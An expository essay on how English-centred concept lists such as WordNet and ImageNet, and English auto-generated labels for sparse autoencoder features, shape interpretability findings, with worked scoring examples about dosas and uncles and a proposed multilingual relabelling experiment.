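As Hauer and Kondrak (2020) describe in *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence*, two words share a WordNet synset if speakers can swap them in some context without changing the meaning. "Gist", "essence" and "core" share a synset because all three fit in "the ___ of the argument". "Crane" belongs to two synsets, one for the bird and one for the machine. WordNet also links each noun synset to broader ones, such as "Pembroke corgi" to "corgi" and "corgi" to "dog". A synset's depth is its number of steps from the top of this hierarchy.

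The synsets follow English distinctions because the test relies on English sentences. WordNet has one synset for "uncle", which covers the brothers of either parent and the husbands of aunts.

### From a dictionary to a thousand classes

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. Their first version had 3.2 million images for 5,247 synsets from 12 branches of the hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit.

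The ImageNet team typed each synset's English synonyms into image search engines, and added translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more pictures. Only about a tenth of the pictures such searches return show the right thing. The team therefore paid online workers to judge whether each picture matched the synset's definition, and kept only pictures that a convincing majority accepted. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove real differences in how people use a word. If workers from two countries disagreed about what counts as a stool, the disputed pictures would drop out, and the category would look more uniform than it is.

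Most research uses a smaller version, ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how these were chosen for an annual competition. In 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random and removed obscure ones. The next year they changed 321, dropping classes such as "New Zealand beach" that are hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. They never tried to choose the concepts that people use most.

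### How the list entered interpretability

In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method that automatically labels the units of an image network. It needs pictures in which people have marked the objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, so the team merged several datasets into Broden, which has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. In ADE20K, one of the main sources, a single expert had named the objects. For colours, Broden used the eleven basic English terms, so a unit that distinguished *siniy* (dark blue) from *goluboy* (light blue), as Russian does, could at best get the label "blue".

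Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, let researchers choose their own concepts instead of taking them from a fixed list. A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a simple classifier to separate them from random pictures, using a network's representations at one layer. The direction that separates the two groups stands for the concept. The researcher can then test whether moving a picture's representation in that direction raises the network's score for an ImageNet class such as "zebra". The method can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of.

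In 2022 Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced CLIP-Dissect, which labels units without hand-marked pictures. It compares the pictures that activate a unit with the pictures that CLIP matches to each word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) reviews findings that CLIP retrieves pictures less accurately for concepts near the top of WordNet and for concepts rare in web data. Labels from CLIP are therefore probably less reliable for very general concepts and for anything that people seldom photograph and caption online.

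In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues also applied WordNet to language models, using more than 900 of its concepts to study the geometry of Gemma and Llama 3. They predicted that the direction for "animal" would be at right angles to the direction leading from "animal" to "mammal", and the models largely fit the prediction. This is evidence that these models represent broad and narrow concepts systematically. But the study tested a hierarchy from an English dictionary on models trained largely on English, so it can't show whether another language's hierarchy would fit as well.

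Recent work still depends on lists of concepts or words. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites an evaluation of sparse autoencoders against concepts people had marked in bird photographs and in COCO, a dataset with 91 kinds of object. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names features using a list of 98,619 English words. Its "British" feature activates for pictures of currency, buildings and food, and for words that are mostly names of cities.

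### Labelling a unit when the right concept is missing

Suppose a network has a unit that responds to dosas, the thin, crisp pancakes of southern India, and the list contains "pancake" and "plate" but not "dosa". Network Dissection first marks the places in the test pictures where the unit is most active. It then compares these with the pixels that annotators marked for each concept:

score = pixels in both sets / pixels in either set

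The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, as long as the score is above 0.04. In this invented example, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, of which 950 show dosas and 50 show plates. The annotators had no better word, so they marked the dosas as pancakes:

| Concept | Pixels marked | In both sets | In either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake | 10,000 | 950 | 10,050 | 0.09 |
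| Plate | 20,000 | 50 | 20,950 | 0.002 |
| Dosa, if it were on the list | 1,000 | 950 | 1,050 | 0.90 |

The unit gets the label "pancake", with a score more than twice the cutoff. Someone who trusted the label would expect the unit to respond to American pancakes, but it doesn't respond to about 90% of the pixels marked as pancake. The low score hints that the label fits poorly, but a unit that responded to many kinds of food could get the same score.

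A wrong label does not always produce a low score. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that all the "canoe" pictures in the set researchers normally use for testing show kayaks, and ImageNet-1k has no class for kayaks. A feature that responded only to kayaks would match "canoe" perfectly. When they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to sort the test pictures by class name, it recognised 48% of the kayak pictures under the name "canoe" and 100% under "kayak".

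Methods differ in what they do with a concept that is not on the list:

- The closed version of the method in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (2026) asks a model to name part of a picture from a list, and records any other answer as "unknown". This loses the answer but at least leaves a trace of the gap.
- *CFM* (2026) gives every feature the word with the most similar CLIP representation, so each feature gets a name however poor the match. The paper states the assumption that its vocabulary is rich enough.
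- SpLiCE, which *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses, describes a CLIP representation as a weighted sum of several words. It could describe a dosa as "pancake" plus "Indian", much as speakers fill a lexical gap with a phrase.

A longer list reduces the problem, but it's hard to know when a list is long enough. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes testing a list by erasing every concept on it from a model's representations and counting how many of the model's predictions change. If too many stay the same, the list has missed something that the model uses. Passing the test is less informative, because the CLIP representations in that paper have 512 numbers and the list has 1,500 concepts. If erasing a concept means removing its direction, removing any 512 independent directions would erase everything, whatever concepts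 they represent, so a list with "pancake" but no "dosa" could pass.

### Scoring features against the hierarchy

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used WordNet's hierarchy as well as its words. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature. They then found the narrowest WordNet category that contained all those classes, and measured how much of it the feature covered:

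coverage = classes that activate the feature / all ImageNet classes in that category

ImageNet-1k has five classes of sharks and rays, which WordNet groups as elasmobranchs. It also has two classes of whales. WordNet follows zoology in placing whales with mammals, so the narrowest category that contains both whales and sharks is "vertebrate", which has 337 classes:

| Classes that activate the feature | Narrowest WordNet category | Coverage |
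|---|---|---|
| The five sharks and rays | Elasmobranch | 5/5 = 1 |
| The five sharks and rays, and the two whales | Vertebrate | 7/337 = 0.02 |

The second feature might represent large sea animals, a sensible concept. English speakers used to call whales fish. This feature scores 0.02, while a feature for a group whose name few English speakers know gets the maximum score.

Across all the layers, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. None of DINOv2's 61,440 original units reached 0.99. Layer 36 of 40 had 90 features that each fully covered a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. This is good evidence that the model has learned some of WordNet's groups. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the feature may respond to nothing coherent, to a texture, or to a group that WordNet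 doesn't have. One stray class can also ruin the score of an otherwise coherent feature, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge.

DINOv2 learned without class labels, which makes this a better test than one on a network trained to name the ImageNet classes. Such a network has to learn those classes, so finding them inside it is weak evidence that other networks would learn them too. But the test is not fully independent of ImageNet. DINOv2's developers selected many of its training pictures for their similarity to those in ImageNet and a few other collections, and Olson and colleagues trained their autoencoders on ImageNet.

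One can also test whether a feature is coherent without naming it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by the similarity of the pictures that activate it, as measured by a second image model. The scores showed very similar patterns when a different model was used to measure similarity. A feature for dosas, or for large sea animals, could score well on this test, though the score would still depend on how the second model represents similarity.

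### Are these the concepts people use?

In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) compared 447 ImageNet concepts with the words people had used for the same pictures. The ImageNet concepts had an average depth of 10.61 in WordNet, compared with 8.92 for people's words. For example, most people say "dog" where ImageNet has "Blenheim spaniel". Liu and colleagues also looked up each ImageNet-1k concept on Wikipedia and found that most had a page in 30 or fewer languages. This is a rough measure of how widely a concept is known, because speakers of a language with a small Wikipedia may know many things that have no page in that language.

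They then built an alternative, MaRVL, for Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. They took 18 broad topics from a dictionary project that covers languages from around the world. For each topic, they asked five native speakers of each language to name concrete things that were common or representative where they lived, and kept the most popular answers if at least two people had given them. Other native speakers chose the pictures.

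The researchers dropped concepts with too few pictures, which left 429, of which 21.1% were not in WordNet. The missing share ranged from 8.0% for Swahili to 30.2% for Tamil. The missing concepts included dosa, *siheyuan* (a Chinese house built around a courtyard) and *yağlı güreş* (Turkish oil wrestling). WordNet therefore contains nearly four fifths of the concepts these speakers chose, though a match doesn't show that WordNet's concept covers exactly the same things as theirs. The researchers asked for concepts representative of each population, which may have favoured distinctive things over chairs and dogs.

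Liu and colleagues also tested models of the time on judging whether statements about pairs of pictures were true, where guessing gives 50%. The models got 71% to 74% right on an existing English dataset and an average of 62% to 65% on MaRVL after machine translation into English. People scored 96%. Translating the Mandarin part by hand raised most scores by only one or two points, so bad translation was not the main reason for the models' lower scores on MaRVL. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining drop of about 10 points to unfamiliar concepts and pictures.

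The worst mismatch between the list and its pictures is in ImageNet's entries for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examined the 2,832 categories under "person" in the full dataset. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated how easily the other 1,239 brought an image to mind, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. "Great-niece" scored below 4. "Daughter" scored 5.0, presumably because the workers pictured a particular daughter, although a photograph of a daughter shows only that someone is female.

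Such categories still have pictures, and this matters for interpretability. The pictures for "mother" mostly show women holding children, because those are what a search engine finds. A feature that activated on them could be labelled "mother" even if it responded only to an adult holding a child. Similarly, a network recognised "ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, with 89% accuracy because many of the pictures showed old artefacts.

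### Across countries and languages

Yang and colleagues cite two studies which found that most ImageNet pictures come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them do worse on pictures from elsewhere. One of these, a 2019 study by Terrance DeVries and colleagues, tested commercial recognition systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on those from the United States. A bar of soap in a poor household looks little like a pump bottle of soap, and some systems labelled it as food.

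People in both households could have the same concept of soap, so the systems' poor recognition of it outside rich countries doesn't show that categories differ. The systems had learned what soap looks like in rich countries, and their failures elsewhere show that a feature labelled "soap" using ImageNet-style pictures may not respond to most of the world's soap.

*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) compared what people mention when they caption the same 3,600 pictures in 31 languages. When a picture contained an animal, food or a person, about two thirds of captions mentioned it on average. Captions in all the languages rarely mentioned bags, watches or jewellery. Languages varied most in how often people mentioned the sky, plants and mountains. In a larger comparison, Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as English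 ones.

In every language, most of the things people mentioned were at depths of 5 to 10 in WordNet, which supports Eleanor Rosch's idea that people prefer a middle level of detail. But the annotators had instructions to be as specific as practical, and to prefer "young boy" to "young child", which may account for some of this agreement.

The method also uses English categories to compare the languages. Berger and Ponti translated every caption into English and matched its nouns to WordNet. They warn that translation might replace a category missing from English with a more general one. A Northern Sami caption about a *čeahci* would become a caption about an uncle. The study can therefore show that people in different places notice similar things, but not that they categorize them the same way.

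### The concept universality principle

Multilingual wordnets are meant to solve this by putting words from many languages into the same synsets. To work out what that requires, Hauer and Kondrak assume that two word senses in different languages belong in the same synset exactly when each translates the other, and that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. It follows that a concept in one language can match at most one concept in another, because two matches would mean the same thing and so be a single concept. They call this the concept universality principle.

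Languages that divide things differently seem to break the principle, but one can always restore it by splitting concepts. Hauer and Kondrak's example is a pair of languages that each have two words for uncles:

| Concept in the shared list | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Father's brother | Word A | Word C |
| Mother's brother | Word B | Word C |
| Aunt's husband | Word B | Word D |

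Neither language has a word for a mother's brother alone, yet the shared list needs that concept. Adding Mandarin would require splitting "father's brother" by whether he is older or younger than the father, and "aunt's husband" by side of the family. Together with "mother's brother", that makes five concepts. English "uncle" would then have five senses, although English speakers think of it as having one.

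The principle is therefore a rule for keeping a consistent list, and it would hold no matter how much languages differed. Wherever two languages place a colour boundary differently, it would create a separate concept for the shades between the two boundaries. Universality in this sense is no evidence that people or models converge on the same concepts.

Hauer and Kondrak tested their theory on an English text and its Italian translation. Among 91,438 matched pairs of words, only 18 seemed to contradict it, and they traced all 18 to errors in the data. But the Italian sense labels had been copied from the matching English words, so agreement was almost guaranteed.

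In practice, most multilingual wordnets don't split concepts in this way. Their builders start from the Princeton WordNet and attach words from other languages to its synsets. Hauer and Kondrak point out that this procedure has no step for adding a synset, so resources such as BabelNet keep the concepts created for English. BabelNet also draws on Wikipedia, which can add concepts that WordNet lacks, such as dosas, but a Wikipedia article about uncles doesn't split the concept of an uncle. Studies that take their test words from BabelNet, such as Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments, will mostly get words that correspond to an English concept.

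### Where a fixed list works

A shared list of concepts makes results comparable. If every laboratory chose its own, nobody could tell whether a method scored well because it was better or because its list was easier. Olson and colleagues used the same classes throughout, so they could show that trained features beat random directions by 479 to 6. Judging by eye is less reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the pictures that activated trained and random features in CLIP. Some trained features were clearer, but many at two of the four layers were ambiguous.

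Scoring methods against a fixed list of concepts allows only a limited comparison between them. A method that happened to find groups like WordNet's would score higher than one that found equally coherent groups of another kind. A fixed list is also a poor basis for claims about how much of a model is interpretable, because a different list would give a different share.

Defenders can add that many of the entries are natural kinds. ImageNet-1k has 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals that exist today. Where species are clearly distinct from one another, a label such as "monarch butterfly" refers to a group that people in any country could recognise. The bird names that Ernst Mayr collected in New Guinea are good evidence for this.

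In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) tested how well ImageNet-1k follows these natural boundaries by asking 20 experts to check all 13,450 test pictures of wild animals. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had earlier found only five errors in 1,500 pictures from all classes, or about 0.3%. Expertise probably explains much of the difference, since most people can't tell a black-footed ferret from a domestic one. Only 2% of the pictures in the black-footed ferret class showed that species.

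The experts also judged 11.5% of the wild-animal classes unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with others. "Tusker", for example, overlaps with "African elephant". Fewer than half of the classes refer to a single species. The natural-kinds defence is strongest for birds, where 7% of labels were wrong, and weaker for reptiles, where 27% were.

Even where ImageNet's classes follow natural boundaries, people chose which species to include. Of the 25 bird classes that each cover a single species, 60% live in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species. ImageNet has 93 classes of wild mammals and 27 of insects, although scientists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. This fits Wentworth's picture, in which people pick different concepts from a common set. A feature that matches one of these bird classes may well represent something in the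 world, but the number of matching features depends partly on which birds Americans know.

The defence doesn't cover dog breeds, which people maintain through selective breeding, or classes such as "laptop" and "notebook", which Kisel and colleagues note are now two names for the same thing. It doesn't help with uncles either. A photograph can't show whether a man is a mother's brother or a father's, so you can't tell from a list of pictures which of the two a feature represents.

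## How features found in models get their labels

Researchers who study language models rarely pick labels from a fixed list. They usually have a second language model write a description of each feature. If the text mentions which side of the family an uncle is on, a label could be "mother's brother" even if nobody had thought of that concept beforehand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced this approach for single neurons. OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, though people still wrote better ones.

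### From passages to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders, and much later work follows similar steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on a model's representations of a large sample of text. Its dictionary might have anywhere from 16,000 to 262,000 features per layer.
2. Run more text through the model (10 million tokens of web pages, in their case) and record where each feature activates.
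3. Show an "explainer" model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and ask for a concise description.
4. Give the description to a "scorer" model, which has to predict where the feature activates in other passages.

The descriptions cost about $200 per million features, so people check very few of them. Language or culture could affect the label at several points:

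| Choice | How it could affect the label |
|---|---|
| Text sample | If writers rarely make a distinction, the autoencoder has little reason to learn it |
| Dictionary size | A small dictionary might have one feature for all uncles, and a large one several |
| Passages shown | If they are all English, the label describes how the feature behaves in English |
| Explainer model | It may prefer groupings that are common in its own training text |
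| Language of the label | English needs a phrase for *jiùfù* (mother's brother), which a concise label may shorten to "uncle" |
| Person who accepts the label | "Uncle" looks correct for every passage about a mother's brother |

### How a description gets its score

Bills and colleagues' score is called simulation. The scorer reads only the description and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each word. The score is the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the predicted ones *p*, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

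r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the description is no help. Suppose a feature activates only for mothers' brothers, and the test text has 20 words:

| Words in the test text | Actual activation | Predicted from "uncle" | Predicted from "mother's brother" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that refer to a mother's brother | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 that refer to a father's brother | 0 | 1 | 0 |
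| 16 others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.1 for the actual activations and 0.2 for those predicted from "uncle". The label "uncle" therefore scores 1.6 / √(1.8 × 3.2), or 0.67, while "mother's brother" scores 1. The score depends on how many near misses, such as fathers' brothers, the test text includes. With no fathers' brothers, both labels would score 1, and with six, "uncle" would score 0.41.

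Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that take less computation. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Detection has the same weakness if the other passages are chosen at random, because few random passages mention an uncle of any kind. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods need a better way to choose passages that don't activate the feature.

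They also asked people to rate descriptions of 81 features. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But fuzzing did badly in a later test of reliability. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score, and at 0 or below, the scores reveal nothing lasting about the features. These are the results for the larger of their two models, Apertus-8B:

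| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Some features may really behave differently on Wikipedia and on program code. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, and even a new random draw from the same collection changed which features scored best. Together, these choices mattered more than the design of the autoencoder, though the scores are often used to compare designs. Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the language of the labels. A study that did would need to repeat the draw many times, because ordinary noise could otherwise look like a difference between English and Mandarin.

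### Three claims in one label

Anyone who labels a feature "uncle" makes three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has this feature | The feature reappears when researchers train the autoencoder again, and removing it changes what the model does |
| The feature covers uncles and nothing else | It activates for every kind of uncle and for no near misses, in each language the model handles |
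| "Uncle" is the right name | Speakers use the word for the same group, and no other name predicts the activations better |

A good score supports the claim about boundaries only for the passages tested, and it is poor evidence that the model has the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on language models with random connections. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions, although those models had learned nothing.

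### Features that depend on the autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting point. In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of features had a close match in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger, 30% did. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features from a typical run appeared in no other run.

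Some of the unmatched features had very good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be read as a list of the features the model truly uses.

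Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were smaller and their matching rule was looser, so this doesn't contradict the lower figures. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Broad concepts may therefore be more reproducible than the overall figures suggest.

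The size of the dictionary affects feature boundaries too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack, along with variants of features that smaller ones have, and it calls the choice of size subjective. Paulo and Belrose describe a related problem in which a general feature for words starting with "L" can fail to activate on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature activates instead. An "uncle" feature could similarly fail to activate on "Uncle Sam". That failure would come from the autoencoder, which is trained to use few features at once, and would reveal little about the model's own concept.

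The autoencoder's training text also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two autoencoders for one small chat model. The one trained on chat data better captured the direction the model uses to refuse requests. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead had the model generate the training text itself, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite this approach as a way to make features more reproducible. Researchers then no longer choose the text, but a model trained mostly on English would presumably write mostly in English.

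*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different languages. It trained matching autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one set on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, then used their features to make each model write in a chosen language. The multilingual dictionaries worked better on every measure for Gemma, while the gains for Llama were smaller. So a dictionary trained only on English can miss or blur something that matters for other languages. The study didn't examine whether the two sets divided concepts differently, or whether their features would get different labels.

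### Features for a single language

Two 2025 studies looked for features that respond to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same sentences in ten languages. For each feature and language, they took the feature's average activation in that language and subtracted its average activation in the other nine. In most languages, a single feature stood out on this measure. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages.

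These features respond to context as well as to individual words. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly when the noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence. Languages also sometimes shared a feature. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used an entropy score to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread over 15 languages. They also required a feature to activate on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of passages in its language, with no other language reaching half its rate. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. The descriptions of these features had a median detection score of 0.75, compared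 with 0.5 for guessing.

The other 99.97% of features are not necessarily universal. A feature that activates on a tenth of all French tokens follows French text in general. A feature for a concept that only French speakers name would activate far too rarely to count as language-specific. A feature that worked in every language but whose concept had the same boundaries as in English would not count either.

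The descriptions sometimes leave out the language. Andrylie and colleagues show two features that their method classified as English. The explainer described one as responding to conversational and narrative fragments, and the other as responding to things like numbers and dates in formal writing. Neither description mentions English, perhaps because the explainer had no other language to compare it with. On Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, one feature of Gemma 2 2B is labeled only "multilingual text", so a reader can't tell from the label which languages activate it. The passages on its page come from the Pile, a mostly English collection.

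### English labels tested in Serbian

A label that fits English passages may not fit passages in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other exactly, so a test can change the script and nothing else.

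Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that activated both on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". The test was how often these features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence:

| Version of the sentence | Failures at layer 16 | Failures at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
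| Russian, original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier, but not to the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic. These failures are more common in languages with less text available. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%.

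Karne chose features that had already worked in English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, so Karne treats that gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The test also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that activated only earlier counted as a failure.

The failures show that features work less widely than their labels suggest. They are not evidence that concepts differ in Serbian, since speakers keep the same concept of an athlete when they switch to Cyrillic. Much of the content does carry over between languages. The sets of active features for an English sentence and a reworded Russian version had an average overlap of 0.39, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

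Features for less common languages may also be harder to reproduce. Gemma 3 splits a Serbian word in Cyrillic into about 2.3 tokens and an English word into 1.2. In GPT-2, unstable features had descriptions that mentioned word fragments more often than stable features did. Nobody seems to have measured whether features for Serbian are less stable.

### Who chooses the name

Paulo and colleagues found that the explainer's descriptions depend on which passages it is given. When given only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, it wrote short, specific descriptions that missed weaker activations. When given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote descriptions that were sometimes too vague to be useful. If a feature responds most strongly to English, the first method will tend to describe its English uses. Karne suggests drawing the passages from several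 languages, which seems an easy improvement.

The labels Karne tested failed at nearly the same rate whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite wrote them. But changing the explainer may not reveal a preference for English groupings, because both models have presumably read much of the same English web and could share that preference. Similarly, if three English speakers accept the label "uncle", that doesn't show that a Mandarin speaker would.

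A newer method labels features without using passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a feature's direction into a model and train the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can describe features it has not seen, including features from other dictionaries. This removes the bias from choosing passages, but the model still has to learn what a good description looks like. If it learns from English labels, it will probably reproduce their categories.

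### Categories chosen in advance

Researchers also decide which categories to study before any feature gets a label. They chose the 50 contrasts used to compare bilingual models, such as white–red and individualism–collectivism. The language features above depend on a list of languages, so a feature shared by Norwegian and Swedish could look specific to one if the other was not on the list.

The best evidence that such choices affect results comes from *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026), a study of models' written reasoning. It measured how 16 properties of the reasoning related to correct answers in maths, using four models and ten languages. The properties included planning, self-checking and similarity to the model's reasoning in English. Most were associated with correct answers, but the strength of the relationship varied by language, and in some languages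 it reversed. On the easier of two sets of problems, almost none of the properties predicted success in English, though they did in other languages. Researchers who studied only English could have concluded that these properties didn't matter.

Ki and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the reasoning texts, which revealed behaviours missing from the list of 16. That is a good reason to use methods that don't start from a list. However, GPT-4o named the new behaviours, so the names still depended on one model's categories. The study shows that the same categories can work differently across languages, but nobody seems to have tested whether researchers from another culture would have written a different list.

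### Steering without a label

A defender of these methods can reply that researchers can test what a feature does without trusting its label. If amplifying a feature makes a model write about uncles, it has that effect whatever anyone calls it. Deng, Wan and colleagues removed features and measured the damage in each language without relying on any description of the features.

Steering a model with a feature can give strong evidence that the feature affects the model's output. It can also reveal features that ordinary labelling misses. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern. They propose scoring such a feature by how much easier it becomes to guess its description after reading the steered text. The feature can then be described by its effects rather than by the text that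 activates it.

Steering also shows that a feature can track something without controlling it, as with Qian and Scherrer's features for closely related languages.

The reply is weaker when the question is exactly what a feature covers. Amplifying a feature in English might produce the word "uncle" whether the feature covers all uncles or only mothers' brothers. Mandarin would be more informative because the model would have to choose between more specific words. If it wrote *bófù*, *shūfù* and *jiùfù* in about their usual proportions, the feature would probably be broad. If it wrote mostly *jiùfù*, which means a mother's brother, the feature would be narrow. This test needs no label, but it works only in a language that makes the distinction, and researchers have to think of using one.

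### A relabelling experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that labels the same features separately in several languages or compares labels written by people from several cultures. Karne's study is the closest, but it tests existing English labels on other languages.

A direct experiment could start with the dictionaries from *Multilingual Steering by Design*, which are public and include Mandarin and Hindi. Researchers would pick several hundred features that respond to relatives, colours, body parts and emotions, plus some for numbers and bird species, on which speakers of different languages should agree. They would collect passages originally written in each language, since translations could carry over the categories of the source language. Native speakers and explainer models would then describe each feature in English, Mandarin or Hindi. Some labellers would see passages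 in the language they label in and others would see passages in a different language, to separate the effect of the text's language from that of the labeller's.

Bilingual scorers would test every description on the same new passages, without translating the description first. The passages would include deliberate near misses. With the 20-word test text from earlier, the simulation scores would be:

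| The feature activates for | English label "uncle" | Mandarin label *jiùfù* |
|---|---|---|
| All the uncles in the text | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mothers' brothers only | 0.67 | 1 |

A careful English speaker could write "mother's brother", and a careful Mandarin speaker could list several words. The experiment would measure, among other things, how often they do so.

Each feature would also need several labellers who share a language and a home town, to show how much people with similar backgrounds disagree. Comparing English speakers from Delhi and Chicago would help to separate the effects of culture from those of language. If labels in different languages predicted the activations equally well, the choice of language would affect only the feature's name. If English labels consistently predicted kinship features better, even when the passages were in Mandarin, that would be evidence that the features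 divide kinship as English does. And if narrow features such as "mother's brother" appeared only in the dictionary trained on 21 languages, then which of the model's distinctions researchers could see would depend on the autoencoder's training text.
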